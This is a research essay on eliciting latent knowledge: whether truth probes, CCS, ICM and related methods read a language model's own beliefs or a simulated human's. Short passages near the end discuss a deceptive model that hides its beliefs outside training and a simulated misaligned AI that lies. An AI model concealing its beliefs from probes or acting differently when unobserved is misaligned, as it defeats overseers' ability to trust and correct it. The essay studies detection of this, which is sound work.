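Many heads encoded the facts accurately. Most did no better than chance at classifying Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers classified it with over 80 per cent accuracy, and some heads encoded both the facts and her belief. Changing these activations also changed the model's answers. Mistral originally got 33 per cent of questions about false beliefs right. Pushing the activations away from the facts raised this to 49 per cent, and pushing them towards "the character believes it and it is false" raised it to 66 per cent. Pushing them towards the character's belief alone did not help (30 per cent). So the model seems to answer from the facts of the story by default, and to need its activations changed to depart from them.

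Other work finds the same imbalance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes of wording. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested cases where a user states a false belief and the model only has to confirm that the user holds it. Models tended to check the claim instead and override the belief, though a single instruction largely corrected this. Very simple worlds may be an exception. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), many attention heads of a video-language model captured a character's perspective, but the videos showed a two-dimensional grid with little else to represent.

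All this favours the central-truth view, with one large reservation. Zhu and colleagues call the all-knowing view the model's own belief, but the model's only evidence that Noor's pitcher contains almond milk is that the narrator mentions it. The probes therefore distinguish a character's view from the narrator's, and the narrator is another person whose account the model follows.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where language models separate a person's belief from reality. They gave models lines such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then copied a small subspace of the activations from one example into another to see whether the answer changed. One subspace holds the colour, whether it is the one Anna believes or the real one. A subspace fitted to control answers about belief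 controlled answers about reality 89 to 95 per cent as effectively. A different subspace, at the position of the question, selects which of the two colours the model reports. The selecting subspaces for belief and reality are nearly perpendicular.

The model doesn't store Anna's beliefs separately, but looks the colour up again when asked about them. It has no special store for reality either, although it gives the real colour by default when asked only about the cup, so the result fits neither of the simpler accounts. A probe on the first slice would find "blue" or "red" but nothing to show whose colour it was. The stories are tiny and state every fact in them, so it is unclear whether beliefs about polygraphs work the same way. The ability to track what a character saw also first appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and four of the eight models that Mallen and colleagues started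 from were below that range.

### When the model itself plays the part

Tracking what Noor believes is different from answering as Noor. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested the second case on Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They fitted a factuality direction to basic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and read it at the answer token. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few exchanges, the direction scored false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. Even before the instruction, it may have been tracking which answer was called for rather than which was true.

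The researchers then fitted a more robust direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and replayed a conversation in which a chatbot enthuses about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The readings stayed roughly the same on basic science questions but reversed on questions about chakras. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A clearly fictional story had much less effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion-parameter one, so increasing scale does not seem to solve the problem.

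CCS did no better. It usually scored below chance on questions related to the conversation, and after a long conversation it was unreliable even on general facts.

The simulation-only view also predicts that the science questions stay steady, because a simulated believer in chakras still knows that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum and disagrees with everyone else only about chakras. The steadiness therefore doesn't show that the model has beliefs of its own that survive the role. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the changes as role-play rather than changes of belief, which leaves open whether the model has a belief apart from the role.

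The study of historical figures by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests the opposite. Prompting and light training on in-character answers shifted their truth probe's scores by similarly small amounts, but heavier interventions shifted them further. Open Character Training teaches the model a character's outlook from a written description, then trains it on self-descriptions in that character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, has the side effect of making a model behave badly in general. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and probe scores again run from 0 (typical falsehood) to 1 (typical truth).

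| Training | Rise in probe score for falsehoods | Stood by falsehoods when challenged | Reasoned from them consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different falsehoods (the probe score is for those that deny or excuse historical atrocities), so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the lightly trained model often retracted Darwin's errors while continuing to speak as Darwin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has no beliefs apart from the role's. The deeper methods make the model's beliefs harder to distinguish from the role's, since they seem to change what the model takes to be true as well as what it says.

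Role-play flipped the probe in Lampinen and colleagues' study but barely moved it in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. The first study read the activations at the model's own answer, while the second read them at the end of a statement in the user's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results hardly changed when they put the statement in the model's turn. Perhaps announcing a role has the same effect as announcing a fiction, and a conversation that drifts into a role has a larger one. But Sturgeon and colleagues also evoked their figures through biographical facts, without naming them, and the probe again moved little. The two studies also used different models, topics and probes, and the conflict between their results is unresolved.

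Probe readings shift with context even when the model isn't prompted to play a character. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a probe's reading of a sentence changed when they put another sentence before it. For example, a premise that describes children playing in water should make "The children are wet" more credible. Probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models generally responded to such premises, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too. The researchers avoided texts that mention specific people, so as not to pick up those people's beliefs, but acknowledged that they still could not easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

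Asking a model about truth can make probe readings more uniform. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes trained on simple arithmetic ranked factual statements almost perfectly when the prompt told the model to assess truth, clearly better than they did without instructions. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements carried over well to short conversations ending in a lie but less well to other formats. Adding a fixed closing line that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation helped considerably. Such requests may cause the model to make a truth judgement it had not been making, or they may cause it to simulate a truthful speaker.

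### Answers that hang together

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set activations aside and look only at behaviour. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions and bets. If the model acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 responses. For the yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

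logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β (which must be positive) are fixed for each prompt. The probability of "yes" can therefore only rise as the belief rises. They inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

The predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons in the right order for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. A model that adopted a new persona for every prompt would not be this predictable, so the strong version of the simulation-only view, in which each answer comes from a different believer, looks wrong for the most capable models on these tasks. But a model that always played the same careful assistant would be just as predictable. Coherence across prompts is therefore evidence of a stable believer, but it doesn't show whether that believer is the model or a role it nearly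 always plays.

The belief also varied with the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences in the reasoning. On a hard question, a model that has not yet reasoned may therefore have no belief for a probe to detect.

### How many truth-like features

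Burns expected a model to have only a few truth-like features because he thought only a few would help it predict text. On a random question, it helps to consider whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would. He usually imagined needing one to three bits of information to pick out the model's own belief from two to eight candidates. Even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, did not seem much worse to him.

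Huben thought there could be hundreds of candidates, including superhuman versions of many political outlooks. They would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority need not be right. He allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest. Burns's ten bits would still be enough to pick one candidate out of hundreds, so the two disagree less about the number than about whether anyone could supply those bits reliably. That depends on the proposals for listing the candidates and choosing among them.

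Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect models to have an extremely large number of features, because models can represent more features than their activations have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it works because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. The researchers say that their reasons are conceptual and that they have no solid empirical evidence.

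A rough calculation suggests that superposition lets a model store many more features than it can use at once. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. A probe for one feature therefore picks up about 1/64 of every other active feature, with a random sign. If k equally strong features are active, the interference adds up to about √k/64. With 40 active features this is about 0.1, which is tolerable, but with 4,096 it is 1, as large as the signal. So a model could have learned the opinions of a vast number of people while representing only a few dozen of them on any one question.

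The evidence on characters fits this. The models that Steele and colleagues studied retrieved Anna's belief when a question called for it, rather than storing it separately in advance. If that is typical, Burns may be about right for a neutral question, and Farquhar and colleagues for the full range of prompts. But Farquhar and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model's own belief is among the features that appear only under certain prompts. A short list of features drawn from one neutral prompt could then omit the model's own belief, which would be a problem for Burns because that is the feature the search is meant to find.

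They also say they would be more optimistic if someone showed, from the model's internal workings, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates. They find it moderately plausible that such a difference exists. Steele and colleagues found a difference of roughly this kind in the separate selectors for belief and reality, but the "reality" in those experiments was a sentence in the prompt, not something the model had worked out.

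## Why the problem grows when the model knows more than people

If a language model knew less than people do, mistaking the human-belief direction for the model-belief direction would do little harm, because people's beliefs would be the better guide. As the model comes to know more than people, the two directions disagree about more questions, and labels that could distinguish them become scarce because people don't know the answers to those questions. The model also gets better at predicting what people believe, so a human-belief probe makes fewer of the errors that would help identify it. Finally, the model's beliefs may become harder to translate into human terms, while imitating a human remains about as difficult as before.

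### A thousand questions

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. People can check 800 of them and believe the right answer to every one. They can't check the other 200. Most people believe the wrong answer to 100 of these, believe the right answer to 40, and have no opinion on the remaining 60.

The model knows the answers to the 800 checkable questions too. It also knows the answers to some of the other 200, spread evenly over the three groups, and holds the human view on the rest. A perfect probe on either direction scores 800 out of 800 on the checkable questions. How often the two probes disagree on the other 200 depends on how many of those answers the model knows.

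| Share of the 200 that the model knows | Model and people give opposite answers | Model is sure, people have no opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 54 | 144 |

In the first row, the probe scores the same whichever direction it reads. In the last row, a probe on the model-belief direction gets 184 of the 200 questions right and 10 wrong, and gives no clear answer on 6. A probe on the human-belief direction gets 40 right and 100 wrong, and gives no clear answer on 60. Collecting more checkable questions wouldn't reveal this difference, because both probes would answer all of them correctly, even if there were 8,000.

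A real search would probably find a mixture of the two directions. In the earlier example of salience, the human belief moved the activations three times as far as the model's own, and the probe weighted the two accordingly. Such a probe gives the human answer on all 90 questions where the two beliefs are opposed. But where people have no opinion, the probe's answer depends only on the model's belief, so it gets 54 of the 60 obscure questions right. Human error therefore harms a mixed probe more than human ignorance does. A researcher who managed to get answers to the obscure questions and tested the probe on those alone might conclude that it had found the model's beliefs.

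### Where the labels stop

If someone works out how to check 50 of the 200 questions, people will soon know those answers, and a probe that tracks informed human belief will get them right too. As more questions are labelled, the two directions therefore agree on more of them. A label can separate the two directions only if the labeller knows more than the human whose beliefs the probe tracks.

AI assistants could extend what people know. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest, but still expect people to know less than the model. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may produce some kinds of knowledge with much less compute than anything resembling scientific research would need. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why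 a particular protein folds as it does. The second might well take far more compute to train. If so, assistants trained with about as much compute as the predictor would leave some of its knowledge unexplained.

Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, and they do more harm as the model learns more. Suppose people have checked 800 questions and unknowingly mislabelled 4. If the model makes the same 4 mistakes, both probes match all 800 labels. If it later learns the correct answers, the model-belief probe's score drops to 796, while the human-belief probe still matches all 800. A researcher who keeps the higher-scoring probe will then wrongly choose the human-belief probe.

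### Better models are better at simulating people

A weak model predicts people's beliefs only roughly. If it predicts them correctly on 95 per cent of 800 checkable questions, a human-belief probe scores 760, and we can identify it from the labels. At 99.9 per cent, the probe scores about 799, and the labels are nearly useless for identifying it. Christiano and colleagues expect that as models reach and pass human ability, it will become less and less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

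But better models may also represent their own view more clearly. Bao and colleagues found that more capable models show a consistent truth direction more strongly. A search tends to find the most salient direction, so the result depends on which of the two strengthens faster as models improve. Either could, and the answer might differ between a model trained only to predict text and one trained to solve problems.

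### The cost of translation

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, a trainer can try to choose between them by penalizing complexity. This seems at first to favour the direct translator, because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, whereas the human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world.

Christiano and colleagues object that the translator must grow with the predictor, while the human simulator stays the same size. Working out how many people are in a room takes little translation if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, more if it uses molecules, and still more if it uses atoms or fields. As an invented example, suppose the human simulator always has a size of 1,000 units, and the translator needs one unit for every thousand variables in the predictor. The translator is then smaller below a million variables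 and larger above that.

They don't think the physics example is realistic, noting that the physical world has only so many layers. They also imagine a predictor that forecasts society using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without a variable for any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the predictor's internal quantities don't match any concept a person would recognize.

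Penalizing computation time instead of complexity gives the direct translator a better chance against the human simulator. The simulator has to reason through much of the human's model to answer even a simple question, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. This saving may grow as the predictor gets larger. But the training questions may be easy for the human's model. In that case, simulation takes a fixed amount of time, while a translator that has to look at a large part of a predictor with 10¹³ variables takes a long time, even if it spends very little on each variable.

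Some inferences are too hard for anyone, such as working out what a well-encrypted message says by looking at it. But the translator could not answer a question about the message either, so such a question gives it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less decisive than their others, and leave open whether some clever set of training questions would make honest translation the faster option.

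A linear probe can't translate, so the language model must do whatever extra computation the direct translator needs compared with the human simulator. It is clear why a model of human writing would work out what people believe, but less clear why it would work out whether a sentence is true when nobody who writes the text knows.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent case from computer science shows how knowledge that people lack can arise, and how easy it is to misread what a probe would have found. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, asks whether, for every ε above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. The Exponential Time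 Hypothesis (ETH) is the claim that for some ε above zero, no algorithm does.

Theorists used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of published results of this kind at hundreds if not thousands. Then, in October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of about

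2^(c · n · log log n / √log n)

for some constant c. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any ε.

Before the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was refuted, a direction for the typical member of the public's belief should have given the sentence "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is true" a credence near 0.5, because that person has never heard of it. There is some evidence of what theorists believed about SETH, a stronger hypothesis that implies ETH. *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) reports that most of the people consulted thought SETH was true, but that this was "far from a universal opinion". After the refutation, Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated, while Ramamohan Paturi, one of the two theorists who proposed it, was surprised, according to their interview in The Standard's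 *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). A direction for the typical theorist's belief should therefore have given a credence well above 0.5 but short of 1.

A model that hadn't yet found the algorithm had roughly the same evidence as the theorists and had read all the papers that took ETH for granted, so its model-belief direction might not have indicated "false". The table shows expected rather than measured results.

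| Stage | Typical theorist's belief | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model looks for an algorithm | probably true | probably true |
| After the model finds one, before anyone reads it | probably true | false |
| After publication | false | false |

Only the middle row shows a stage with latent knowledge, and that stage was short. OpenAI dates its model's proof to 16 October, the computer check to the next day and the announcement to 26 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The model had written out its ETH proof, so anyone with access could read it without a probe. In the SmartVault, by contrast, the tampering appears only in the predictor's internal computation.

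The case is more useful as a source of labels. OpenAI's proof was checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so the result doesn't depend on what experts believed. Other results have also settled questions before people knew the answers. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI's agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and that proof also passed a check in Lean. OpenAI's AI also disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made less progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true.

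Researchers could use such results to test probes on a model whose training ended before the proofs appeared. If the probe classifies ETH as true, it may be tracking what theorists believe, or what the model believes if the model agrees with them. The question distinguishes the two only if the model has worked out the answer. A probe that simply reverses expert opinion would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of refuted conjectures, so the test should include conjectures that turned out to be true.

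A label from Lean applies only to the exact formal statement it checked, and someone has to confirm that the statement means what it should. For example, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the statement verified for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) gives a slightly weaker running time than OpenAI's paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

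These labels can separate a model's beliefs from those of experts who haven't seen the proof, but not from those of a person who has the proof and can check it in Lean, because that person would accept the result too. The labels are also unavailable for questions that have no formal proof, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault.

### Whether a predictor represents truths nobody knows

Collin Burns thought that a model with superhuman knowledge would represent whether a sentence is true in a readable form, even when no human knows the answer, much as current models represent whether a film review is positive. If it didn't do so by default, he expected that a suitable prompt or a small change to its training would be enough. He put the odds at about 75 to 80 per cent, mostly because the model could be prompted or adjusted in this way.

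He argued for this by imagining a prompt full of extremely hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, where the model knows the answers and people don't. A good predictor should continue with more correct answers because the earlier ones were correct. Tracking whether the speaker has been telling the truth helps it do that, so the truth of each sentence becomes a useful feature. The prompt might only need to suggest a reasonable chance that a truthful, superhuman speaker wrote the text.

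That prompt would have been difficult to assemble when Burns wrote this in 2022. Machine-checked proofs now make a mathematical version possible. The examples would again have to include both confirmed and refuted conjectures, or the model might infer that the speaker likes to contradict experts.

Burns also saw that the hypothesis could fail if a model has superhuman concepts that it never connects to language, as with MuZero, a game-playing system that doesn't need to describe its positions in words.

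A researcher working on ELK replied in the comments that the first step was convincing, and that the second was too if "represent" was interpreted generously. But a feature can be present in a form that is hard to read. On this view, the question is whether "report the truth" is a simpler instruction than "use what you know to give the answer that minimizes the loss". When people supply the labels, the second instruction includes the human simulator. The commenter thought truth would more likely than not be simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level, but was much less clear on why a claim about something people don't understand would have a simple representation.

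Burns and the commenter disagreed less about the odds than about the reason for optimism. Burns hoped to combine enough unsupervised properties to single out the truth. The commenter thought that most unsupervised methods, like supervised methods that penalize complexity, depend on the truth having a simple representation. If that representation is simple enough for a linear probe to find, both approaches have a good chance, because calculating answers that merely look true would be far more complicated. But if the language model also represents what people believe along a linear direction, a probe can read those beliefs directly instead of calculating them.

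The ETH example suggests that Burns's argument works best for facts that affect the text a model has to predict. He imagined a model that predicts news articles from their publication dates. An epidemic that nobody has noticed yet will appear in later articles, so the model benefits from representing it before people know. The falsehood of ETH had no such effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* calculates that algorithms of this kind don't beat the best earlier ones on 3-SAT problems in general until there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than any computer could store. Even though ETH was false, no program would have behaved differently. But theorists' belief in ETH shaped hundreds of papers, so representing that belief would have helped a model predict them, and discovering the truth would have helped very little.

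Training on problems with checkable answers changes those incentives, because the model is rewarded for being right even when people are wrong. But this reward is only available for problems where something can check the answer.

Greater knowledge does make the two directions easier to tell apart once a researcher has found both, because they disagree more often. In the last row of the table of 1,000 questions, they give opposite answers to 45 per cent of the uncheckable questions, so testing five of the uncheckable questions at random gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one contradiction. If they disagreed on only 1 per cent, the same chance would require about 300 questions.

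Contradictions between the two directions don't show which one is the model's own. Burns suggested looking at questions where only one direction gives a confident answer, on the assumption that people know less than the model. Researchers can also add questions people can't check to the training data of an unsupervised search, so that the two features are no longer correlated and the search can separate them. The risk is that the search will do much worse on such mixed data, as CCS did with Mallen and colleagues' quirky models.

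### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* offers some evidence that a search without labels can get past human judgement. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't read activations. It looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The score for a set of labelled examples D is

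U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability that the model gives that label after reading the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

In one of the paper's examples, if one label marks honesty as more harmless than lying, the model assigns a higher probability to another label marking writing correct code as more harmless than hacking the tests. Reversing both labels would also be consistent, but it scores lower because it doesn't fit the meaning of "harmless" that the model has learned. ICM therefore avoids the sign problem in CCS, but it relies on that learned meaning.

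The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. With the paper's settings, it would accept a drop of 5 in U about 61 per cent of the time at the first step and about 2 per cent by the thousandth.

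The most relevant test was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators averaged about 60 per cent accuracy. ICM reached 80 per cent, about the same as training on the correct labels. The annotators never picked both posts in a pair, so their judgements were logically consistent even though they were often wrong.

If ICM had recovered what an ordinary reader would guess, it should have scored about 60 per cent. It must have found something else, which makes this test better evidence than the earlier ones on sentiment or arithmetic, where people can also reach the right answer. But the question is unusually favourable because an author's gender affects the words they write, so estimating it helps a model predict text. Readers' guesses about a blogger's gender rarely appear in the text. The human-belief direction may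 therefore have been weak here, though it could be strong for popular misconceptions. An expert in writing style might also have done much better than the five annotators.

On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, ICM came within about a point of training on the correct labels when it used the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter version. If larger models were drawn more strongly towards popular misconceptions, the larger model should have fallen further short. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two models and one benchmark. Anyone can also look up the correct answers to TruthfulQA, so ICM could have found what a careful researcher would believe rather than what the model believes.

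The score does not inherently favour truth over a shared human view. Suppose 100 questions about misconceptions have two possible sets of labels, one correct and one that follows popular opinion, and neither contains a contradiction. If the model predicts each correct label from the others with probability 0.90 and each popular label with probability 0.95, the sums of the log probabilities are −10.5 and −5.1, so the search selects the popular labels. Such labels could be very predictable because someone who believes one common myth is likely to believe others. When the researchers removed the consistency term on TruthfulQA, results became only moderately worse, so most of the performance came from predictability.

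The paper also includes a task on which ICM was bound to fail. Each example contained two poems, and the preferred one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. The paper concludes that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. But this preference was one person's arbitrary taste, which no method could have inferred without labels, so we can learn little from the failure about how salient a truth must be for ICM to find it.

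### Learning from a weaker supervisor

ICM does not use a human supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization, which Collin Burns and others studied in 2023, instead trains a stronger model on a weak supervisor's labels to draw out what it can do. The danger, as with the human simulator, is that the stronger model may learn to predict the supervisor, mistakes included, because this fits the labels better than learning the task does.

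Predicting the supervisor's answers has an advantage over learning the task only if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. A model can't predict random mistakes on new questions, so the best it can do is learn the task. Popular misconceptions do follow a pattern, and a model trained on human writing has learned it before it receives any labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports some later results on what a model loses by learning from an imperfect supervisor. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on labels from three sources, including GPT-4o, a commercial chat model trained extensively on human labels.

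| Task | Benchmark's labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca (helpful and harmless answers) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The benchmark's labels are correct answers except on Alpaca, where each is one person's judgement. On that task, GPT-4o's labels did almost exactly as well as the human ones. The paper suggests that the human data used to train commercial models may limit how well they judge helpfulness. If so, one model would have passed a limit on human judgement to another. The largest loss was on misconceptions, where GPT-4o's labels led to a score ten points lower than the correct labels did. This is consistent with a student picking up its supervisor's mistakes, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether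 the student made the same errors as GPT-4o.

Labels from the five annotators also did not elicit the model's full ability to identify an author's gender. But those labels covered just 48 training examples and were only 53.8 per cent accurate. A model could do badly because it imitated the annotators or because labels so close to chance contained very little information about the task.

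## Proposals for telling the two directions apart

A model's beliefs and a human's beliefs both pass consistency tests, and adding more logical constraints probably won't change that. Telling the two directions apart therefore requires some other difference between them. The most obvious one is that people have no opinion on many questions that a capable model could answer.

### Questions on which people are undecided

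Collin Burns proposed comparing the two directions on questions that a model might be able to answer but most people can't. For example, a typical person has no idea whether a newly designed protein will bind to its target, but a model with superhuman knowledge of biology might be confident. The human-belief direction should then give a score near 0.5, and the model-belief direction a score near 0 or 1.

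The confidence term in the CCS loss, the square of the smaller score, already measures this. Here it is for a true statement and its denial:

| Whose belief | Statement | Denial | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, confident and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Human, no opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Human, confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

The consistency term is zero in every row. The undecided human's loss is a hundred times the model's, so on questions like these the loss strongly favors the model's direction over the human-belief direction. The confidently wrong human has the same loss as the model, so popular misconceptions don't help the search tell the two directions apart.

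Even a few obscure questions can make the two averages very different. If people are undecided on one question in ten and confident about the rest, their average is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0025, or about 0.027. That is eleven times the average of a model that is confident on every question. But if the model knows the answers to only half of the obscure questions, its average rises to 0.015, and people's average is less than twice as large.

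A reader objected in the comments that a simulated human could be quite sure of a wrong answer, especially when someone is deceiving people who think they have all the relevant facts. The SmartVault's owner is in this position when looking at a picture of a diamond. Burns replied that researchers choose the test questions, so they can choose ones on which nobody has an opinion. The reader accepted this, but the reply relies on the assumption that the same direction carries the model's beliefs about both proteins and the diamond.

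The reader also worried that a deceptive model might represent only what a simulated human would believe whenever it is not in training. In that case, no choice of questions would help. Burns had excluded such cases by assuming that the model doesn't try to obscure its representations.

A more ordinary problem is that a direction that gives confident scores where people have no opinion might track an overconfident speaker's beliefs, or something that isn't a belief, rather than the model's knowledge. For a question about the number of pigeons in Paris in 1789, for example, the most confident feature would be the belief of a character who claims to have counted them. One check is to include questions that the model can't answer either and see whether the scores move towards 0.5.

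Canavan and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the value claims. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

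where G is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on politics, and μ is the average of each. The result approaches 1 when the political scores all sit near the mathematics average, and it is 0.5 when the two sets have the same distribution. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, though some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

If the two averages are equal, a score below 0.6 means that the variance of the political scores is at least two-thirds that of the mathematical ones. But a method can also get a low score by separating the two topics. Even if every political claim received the same score, the method's score would fall to 0.6 if the two averages were about 1.15 standard deviations of the mathematical scores apart. Both failures occurred. CCS mostly separated the examples by data set, while a prompting method that repeatedly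 relabels its own examples was good at mathematics but overconfident about politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that this caused some of the separation.

Value claims are also an imperfect substitute for questions nobody can answer, because people have opinions about guns, and a model that represents those opinions could reasonably give confident scores. So the result shows that confidence is an unreliable sign of knowledge in these methods, but it doesn't test Burns's proposal directly.

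### A third class besides true and false

An ordinary probe has to place an unanswerable statement somewhere between true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third class for statements that can't be classed as true or false from what the model has learned. Its examples of these use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and it also includes facts about cities, medicines and word meanings. It tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

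The researchers let two-class probes abstain. They used conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and counted a statement as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence. They even gave confident labels to words like "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything.

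The paper's alternative trains three separate probes, for true, false and neither, and combines their outputs. It uses every token and learns which ones are informative. This method performed better and generalized better to other topics. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, whereas a CCS probe has only one direction and so must treat them as opposites.

A three-class probe could sharpen Burns's test by giving "people have no opinion" its own label, instead of a score of 0.5 that might just mean a bad probe. But a probe for what people know would fit all the training labels, because people know every fact labelled true or false, and neither people nor the model knows anything about Staakess. The third class separates the two directions only on statements that the model knows and people don't, and nobody can label those. The probe might also simply learn to spot made-up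 words. The researchers recommend trying more natural examples, such as events after a model's training data ends.

### Listing the candidates

Burns's broader plan was to list every truth-like feature in a model and then identify which one represents the model's own belief. After finding one feature with CCS, a researcher would search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and repeat this until no more turn up. If only two features remained, one bit of information would be enough to tell which was the model's belief, and the test on obscure questions could provide it.

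Requiring features to be uncorrelated is a problem on ordinary questions, where the model and a typical human mostly agree. For two yes-or-no features that are each "yes" half the time, the correlation is the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the model and the human disagree on 5 per cent of the questions, the correlation between their beliefs is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so a search that has found one would exclude the other. Requiring perpendicular weights instead doesn't solve this, since Fabien Roger's reruns of CCS produced 20 perpendicular probes that may all have partly aligned with the same direction.

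To make the two beliefs uncorrelated, researchers would need a set of questions on which the beliefs disagree about half the time. Known myths and obscure facts could provide some of the disagreements. The set would also need questions that humans answer correctly, because if a human were wrong about every question, the human's answers would have a correlation of −1 with the truth, and a probe could then read either belief by flipping its sign.

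Burns also considered a harder pair of candidates, the model's honest belief and its simulation of what a misaligned AI would say. He imagined a researcher who had found both but didn't know which was which. The simulated AI lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns hypothesized that a liar has to keep track of its lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. The researcher would train a predictor of the disagreements on each set of representations and identify the set that predicts them better as the liar's.

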